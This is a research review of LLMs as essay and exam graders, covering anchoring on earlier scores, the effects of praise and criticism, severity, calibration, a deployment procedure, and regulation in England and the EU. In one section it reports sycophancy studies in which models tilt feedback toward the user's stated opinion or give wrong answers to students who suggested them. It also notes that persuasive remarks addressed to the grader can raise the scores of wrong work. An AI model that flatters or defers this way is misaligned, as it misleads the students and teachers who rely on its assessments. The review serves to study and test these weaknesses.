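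In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge 20 texts of decent quality, five of them creative writing, and told it that each was a revision with an earlier score of, say, 2.3 out of 5. They drew these scores at random from the range below 4, so the scores carried no information about the texts.

| What the judge reads | Judge | Scale | Average change |
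|---|---|---|---|
| The answer has been carefully revised | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–10 | +0.78 |
| Most reviewers found it helpful | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–10 | −0.46 |
| Most reviewers found it unhelpful | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–10 | −1.56 |
| It is a revision with a low earlier score | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0–5 | −0.71 |
| It is a revision with a low earlier score | GPT-4.1 | 0–5 | −0.41 |
| It is a revision with a low earlier score | Llama 3.3 70B | 0–5 | −0.03 |

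Criticism has a much larger effect than praise. Xu and colleagues found that unfavorable wording, averaged over all the kinds they tested, lowered the seven judges' scores by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3 14B). Favorable wording raised scores by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, and that average excludes two kinds of favorable note that had the opposite effect. The judges' scores for the plain answers averaged between 5 and 6, so they had plenty of room to rise. Favorable wording made practically no difference to the scores from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the graders in the Mathew study.

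Whether the effect of bad reviews is a bias is debatable. If most reviewers really did find an answer unhelpful, that is useful information about the answer. But a grader's job is to score the text against the criteria, and here the text was the same.

The effect of an earlier score is harder to defend and could easily occur in schools, for example when a teacher pastes in a revised essay along with the first draft's grade. Showing a low earlier score reduced the share of texts given a passing score of 4 by 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 22 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On the creative writing, scores fell by an average of 0.28 points across all eight judges. In a smaller follow-up, neither warning the judge to disregard the information nor having it reason before scoring reduced the drop. Part of the drop may come from the word "revision" and the attempt number, which the judge saw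 together with the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only low earlier scores, so it is unknown whether a high grade on the first draft would raise the next one.

The newest judges seem to resist some of this wording. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with prompts claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers. None of the five met the study's criterion for bias, which requires wrong reactions to clearly more than 5 in 100 prompts beyond chance. Emotional tone still swayed them about as much as it swayed two judges from 2024. But GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, which may also have made them less clear. The judges also chose between two answers, so the results don't show how many points a single essay would gain or lose.

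### Texts that sound sure of themselves

A student who can't change the teacher's prompt could still try to influence the grade by writing more confidently. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of confident wording on LLM reviews of 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 5 wrote a more confident and a less confident version of each paper, with instructions to preserve the claims, evidence and length. Six LLM reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the versions separately and consistently preferred the more confident ones.

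This may be more of a penalty for doubt than a reward for confidence. The originals had 1.5 hedges (words like "perhaps" or "appears") per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the less confident versions had 13.6, so the less confident versions were much further from normal academic prose. They also preserved the facts slightly less well, according to an automatic check.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues, who kept both versions grammatical, found only small and inconsistent score differences between English with native and non-native features. Jadhav and colleagues found large penalties for non-native phrasing, but their non-native versions contained mistakes such as wrong articles and prepositions. Graders may penalize the errors more than the non-native features themselves.

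The closest test of an essay that openly praises itself is again in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*. Adding a stock sentence in which the student promises to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" raised the average score by 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The sentence flatters the student, but it also describes behavior that the test is supposed to reward, so the small gain might be deserved.

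### Telling the grader who likes the essay

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) measured it in feedback on arguments, poems and math solutions. The researchers added a remark to the prompt, such as "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the argument", and had GPT-4 judge whether the feedback became more positive. It often did, and it became more negative when the user said they disliked the text. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the same kind of test. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated a classroom and found that five LLMs were much less likely to give the correct answer to a student who had suggested a wrong one.

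These experiments measured comments and answers, not grades. Mathew and colleagues found that warmer comments come with higher grades in prompts where nobody had expressed an opinion. A remark from the teacher could make the comments kinder without changing the score, and the praise in the feedback would then be a worse guide to the score.

None of these studies tested whether praise from the teacher, praise by the student or a previous grade changes the scores of student essays graded against a writing rubric. Given the results for other texts, it is plausible that criticism or a low earlier grade would affect the scores, and less plausible that praise would affect them much. Systems that grade exams also need to withstand students who address the grader directly. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) warns that an LLM might obey a request for a top grade, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues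 (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive remarks slightly raised the scores of wrong math solutions.

### A test that crosses both changes

A single experiment can compare the effect of a trait with the effect of wording. It could use 200 of the Task 7 stories about patience, half with high and half with low human scores. Each story exists in two versions, intact and with its sentences shuffled. The teacher's prompt introduces it in one of three ways:

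- **Neutral:** the story comes from a class exercise.
- **Praise:** the story comes from a class exercise, and the teacher thinks it is excellent.
- **Criticism:** the story comes from a class exercise, and the teacher thinks it is poor.

That makes six combinations. Scoring each story five times in every combination, with a separate request for each of the four traits, takes 24,000 requests. Because every story appears in every combination, the teacher's opinion is unrelated to the story's quality. The neutral remark is needed because any added sentence can change a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found that a note describing an answer's author as a software engineer changed about as many verdicts as notes about religion or sexuality.

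Human raters should score a sample of the intact and shuffled stories without any remark, to establish how many points a story should lose for being shuffled. The model version must stay fixed, since Sunkavalli found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

The effect of the trait is the average score of the intact stories minus the average score of the shuffled ones. The effect of the wording is the average score after praise minus the average score after criticism. Comparing each of these two averages with the neutral condition shows whether praise or criticism is responsible for the difference.

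| Result | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| Shuffling lowers the organization score about as much as it does for human raters, and the remarks change nothing | The grader follows the rubric trait |
| The remarks move the scores, and shuffling hardly does | The grader follows the praise and criticism it reads |
| Both move the scores | It follows both, and the sizes of the effects show which matters more |
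| Shuffling lowers all four trait scores equally, well beyond what human raters do | It scores a general impression, whatever the trait is called |
| The remarks matter more for shuffled stories than for intact ones | Wording fills in where the quality is unclear |
| Neither moves the scores | It is insensitive to organization, and perhaps to other traits too |

The researchers should repeat the experiment with other traits, because a grader that ignores sentence order may still respond to missing details or bad grammar. They could also move the praise into the story, as a last line in which the student calls it moving and well told. A teacher might reasonably take off a point for that line, so human raters would have to score those versions as well.

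Finally, the model should write feedback after each score, and the researchers should count the praise in it. If the teacher's remark makes the feedback warmer while the scores stay the same, the wording affects only the comments. If shuffling lowers the organization score but the feedback still praises the organization, students can't rely on the comments to learn why they lost points.

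## Deciding what the scores can be used for

How a score can be used depends on its reliability, its validity, and what happens to the student if it is wrong. A grader that is sometimes wrong can still give a teacher a second opinion, but it isn't accurate enough for an exam board that fails every student below a fixed score.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if grading the same essay again produces the same score. It is valid if it measures what people take it to measure, such as how well the student organizes an argument. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers will agree on the score, but it reveals little about how well the student can write. A program that only counted an essay's words would also be perfectly reliable.

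The match between scores and feedback that Mathew and colleagues found doesn't show that the scores are reliable or that they measure the rubric traits. Suppose a model scores the same letter twice, first giving it a 5 and praising its organization, then giving it a 3 and criticizing its organization. The feedback fits the score both times, but the scores aren't reliable. Now suppose the model gives every long letter a 5 and calls it well organized. The feedback still fits and the scores are reliable, but they measure length rather than organization.

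Anyone can test reliability by having the model score the essays again, but validity is harder to establish. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, Williamson emphasizes that agreement with human marks isn't enough, and that a model trained to predict those marks may copy the markers' flaws. Williamson calls for evidence from the particular qualification, its students and question types, and for more evidence when more depends on the result. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) support the point about question types in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. They compared five models with human markers on structured questions, essays and scientific plots, and found that the validity of the marks depended strongly on the task.

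### Severity and repeated scoring

Sunkavalli compared twelve models' scores on Brazilian ENEM essays with scores that people had given on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a range of 219 points. The models' correlations with the human scores all lie between 0.47 and 0.56, but correlation doesn't measure severity. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have a correlation of 0.53, although Sonnet scores the essays 149 points lower on average.

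Trained human raters differ much less than the models do. On each ASAP set, the two human raters' average scores differ by at most about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages span 15% to 33% of it. That comparison is a little unfair because it compares the extremes of eleven models with only two people. But when Sunkavalli compares standard deviations instead, the models' severity still varies 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

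Averaging repeated scores from the same model doesn't help with this. The table breaks down the variance of the ENEM scores by source.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 56.7% |
| Differences between questions | 3.5% |
| Some models are harsher than others overall | 16.7% |
| Some models are harsher than others on particular questions | 1.0% |
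| Models disagree about particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same model scores the same essay differently | 7.8% |

Averaging reduces only the last row. The usual measure of how repeatable the average of k scores is, called dependability, is

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance / k)

With the shares in the table, one score gives 56.7 / (56.7 + 7.8), or 0.88, and the average of three gives 0.96. Nine of the twelve models reach 0.80 with a single score, and the other three need two. Much of the remaining variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting temperature to zero removes between 38% and 100% of that variation, depending on the model.

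LLM scores are already fairly reliable, and making them more reliable doesn't remove the larger errors. On the stories about patience in ASAP set 7, the best model's typical error was 3.54 points after averaging three scores, while the two human raters typically differed by 1.88 points.

### Calibration and cut scores

Severe grading does the most harm when a fixed score decides who passes. On the ENEM essays, Amazon's Nova Lite averages 148 points below the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays pass by the human score but fail by the model's.

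Calibration corrects the offset. People score a sample of essays, called anchors, the model scores the same ones, and every later score from the model is shifted by the average gap:

calibrated score = M + (mean of H − mean of M over the anchors)

If an essay has a human score of 640 and Nova Lite gives it 500, adding 148 points brings it to 648, and the student passes. With 100 anchors, this adjustment cut Nova Lite's false fails to 10% of all essays. But it also raises an essay with a human score of 560 and a model score of 470 to 618, so that essay passes when it should fail. False passes rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of the essays still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should make such decisions unassisted.

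More anchors would hardly help. Averaged over the models, the typical error was 191 points without calibration and 160 with 100 anchors. A straight-line conversion, which can also stretch or shrink the scale, brought it to 154. No straight-line conversion can get the typical error below

SD(H) × √(1 − r²)

Sunkavalli's figures imply a standard deviation of about 180 points for the human scores, and the average correlation is about 0.52, so calibration can't reduce the typical error below 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or about 154 points. It has already reached that limit. Giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180 points.

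Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, which are from online practice platforms. ASAP set 1 allows a fairer comparison because it has two trained raters, though only for uncalibrated scores. With a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the essays that a model failed but the second rater passed made up between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66% across the models. The essays that the first rater failed but the second rater passed made up 4%.

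### Results from schools and universities

Christodoulou and Wheadon (April 2026) are much more optimistic. They work for No More Marking, a company that sells AI-assisted comparative judgment to schools. In comparative judgment, a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. On children's creative writing, two people agree about 85% of the time, and the company's AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. Corrected for the 50% agreement expected from guessing, agreement is about 0.70 between two people and 0.65 between the AI judges and people.

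Comparing essays in pairs probably explains part of the good result. A harsh judge is harsh on both essays, so the harshness cancels out, and a judge who only picks the better essay can't push scores toward the middle. The percentages also depend on how different the paired essays are, since a very good essay is easy to tell from a very bad one.

Their other evidence is weaker. The AI judges' scores rise with age along the curve that earlier research on children's writing would predict, but older children also write more, so a word counter might produce a similar curve. Christodoulou has tried and failed to think of a way to trick the judges into giving an undeserved top mark, but the company has yet to run systematic attacks. The two also acknowledge that the AI judges still struggle with unusual responses.

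Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion at Cardiff and Melbourne in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, the study of 50 bioscience essays that Times Higher Education reported on. When two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant (both now old), marked 15 of the essays five times, the overall mark typically varied by only 1.5 to 2 points out of 100.

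These repeatable marks bore little relation to the human ones. The researchers estimate that the models would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked 50, and about 67 to one marked 80. The line relating the models' marks to the human marks has a slope of 0.04, where perfect agreement would give 1. Each essay had only one human marker, so regression to the mean explains part of the low slope. But if the human marks were as noisy as those of one ASAP rater, correcting for the noise would raise the slope only to about 0.05.

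The models' marks differed from human marks much more on single essays than on average. Depending on the model and prompt, the average overall mark was between 3.6 points below the human average and 7.3 above it, while the gaps for single essays ran from 24 points below to 21 above. Showing the models some human marks, with or without the markers' comments, helped only modestly and inconsistently.

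The two sets of results are hard to compare because they come from different writing, students and methods. The company's figures would be more convincing if independent researchers replicated them. The Cardiff and Melbourne study is closer to what a teacher does when pasting an essay into a chatbot and asking for a mark.

### A procedure for using the scores

Anyone who still wants to use a model's scores can limit the damage in six steps.

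1. **Collect anchor essays.** They should come from the same task and the same kind of students, cover the whole scale, and have scores from two people working independently. Borrowed anchors won't do, because a model's severity changes with the setting. Switching the ENEM rubric from separate traits to a single score moved severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and rewording the English rubric changed which models were harshest. The cost is human time. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that reading 50 essays of 1,500 words and writing 200 words on each means processing 85,000 words, almost as many as in Orwell's *1984*. A teacher with 50 students doesn't even have 100 essays to use as anchors.

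2. **Calibrate.** The arithmetic costs nothing, and a few anchors go a long way. Ten of them reduced the typical error on ENEM from 191 to 167 points, about three quarters of the improvement that 100 achieved. The drawback of a small sample is luck. The uncertainty in the offset is roughly 160/√n points for n anchors, which is 51 points for ten and 16 for a hundred. A single offset also can't undo compression, so some human-scored essays should stay out of the calibration to check for it.

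3. **Fix the model version.** When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the scores fell by 133 points on average. Moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125, and the other three version changes shifted them by −71, +45 and −19. A school that upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would conclude that its students had become much worse at writing. The price of staying put is missing out on better models, and a provider can withdraw the old version anyway.

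4. **Rescore the anchors on a schedule.** A hosted model can change without notice. Han and Zheng (2026) also saw mild fluctuations over time in the scores of an AI marker called AutoMarkGPT, which was otherwise more consistent than human raters. Comparing old and new scores on 20 anchors would catch each of the four larger version shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift takes about 100 anchors. This is cheap. Sunkavalli's 110,571 requests cost about $460, so scoring 20 anchors three times would cost about 25 cents, or more if the model also writes feedback. About one check in twenty will raise a false alarm.

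5. **Score each trait in a separate request.** This roughly halved the halo in Sunkavalli's test, at the price of four or five times as many requests and a separate calibration for each trait. Each essay should also get a new chat. When Kay and colleagues gave a model one essay after another in the same chat, its marks averaged about 7 points above the human ones and bunched together more than under any other condition. They don't know why.

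6. **Send doubtful and borderline essays to a person.** Repeating the request is a poor way to find doubtful essays, since a model can give the same wrong score every time. Disagreement between two different models is probably a better signal, and so is garbled or unusual text. A random sample of the remaining essays would show what these signals miss.

The last step, human review of essays near the pass mark, can use up most of the time that the model saves. If the typical error is 160 points and the pass mark is 600, reviewing every essay within one typical error means reviewing scores from 440 to 760, which probably includes well over half of the ENEM essays. Even at the edges of that range, about one essay in six would be on the wrong side of the pass mark if the errors follow a bell curve. Williamson also calls it challenging to include human review without losing the efficiency gains.

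### Support, second check or scoring at scale

Mathew and colleagues recommend LLMs as support for teachers because the scores match the feedback, but this is a weak argument. A better one is that a teacher who reads the essay can overrule the model, though this safeguard is lost if the teacher only skims the essay and approves the score.

Comments raise a different problem. Copeland, a quality assurance manager at a business school, argues that students who get AI-drafted feedback with little input from the instructor miss the expertise they came for. When asked, students tend to be "vehemently opposed" to AI marking, according to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026). But Kay and colleagues also cite research in which some students considered AI evaluators fairer than people when the process was transparent.

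Using the model as a second check on human marks is easier to defend. A person and the model both score every essay, and a second person reviews those where the two scores differ widely. The model's mistakes then mostly waste the reviewer's time rather than change students' marks. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after each of her company's assessments. She reports that most come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting, which is the kind of error a second check should catch.

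The scores still need calibration, or a harsh model will flag nearly every essay. If the gaps between model and human marks on the ENEM essays follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 160 points, flagging every gap above 100 points would send about half of the essays to a second human grader. A threshold of 300 would flag about 6% and find only gross errors. Because the model compresses its scores toward the middle of the scale, the flags would often fall on the best and worst essays, even when the human marks were right.

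The third position is to let models do most of the scoring and have people monitor them. At No More Marking, AI judges make 90% of the judgments and people make 10%, which is enough for people to see every piece of writing twice. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes another project, which had over 91% agreement with benchmark marks on tens of thousands of responses. The system automatically referred low-confidence responses to people. The association, which represents the industry, doesn't name the project or say what kind of responses it marked. Agreement of 91% would be unremarkable for short factual answers, but for long essays it would be far better than anything in Sunkavalli's audit.

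Scoring at scale is therefore plausible where the same task is repeated every year and there is a budget for the anchors and the monitoring. The published evidence doesn't yet support scoring at scale with prompted models that give essays an absolute score.

### The rules in England and the EU

Exam boards in England can't use AI as the sole marker of students' work in regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels. Ofqual (2024) prohibits this because its rules require human judgment in marking decisions and because it considers the risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency unacceptable. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that the rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves for the awarding body's qualifications. A more accurate model would still not qualify as an assessor, because Ofqual defines an assessor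 as a person (Gateway Qualifications).

Ofqual published an updated policy on July 16, 2026, but its notice, reprinted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, describes the regulatory approach as unchanged. Ofqual is more open to using AI for second checks. Williamson's paper calls quality assurance a promising application that Ofqual particularly supports, and Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, also sees potential in using AI to train markers. Ofqual doesn't regulate university degrees, so none of this applies to them.

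The EU's AI Act allows systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes but classes them as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, interpret the high-risk categories. The Commission's help site for the Act gives the example of systems that grade tests, quizzes and exams that count toward a final evaluation. The example includes systems that only propose grades, so having a teacher confirm the grade doesn't by itself take a system out of the category.

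These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to July 27, 2026. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education, from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, the Act's high-risk rules don't require anyone to measure an LLM grader's severity or check its scores, even if a school in the EU uses it for marks that count.
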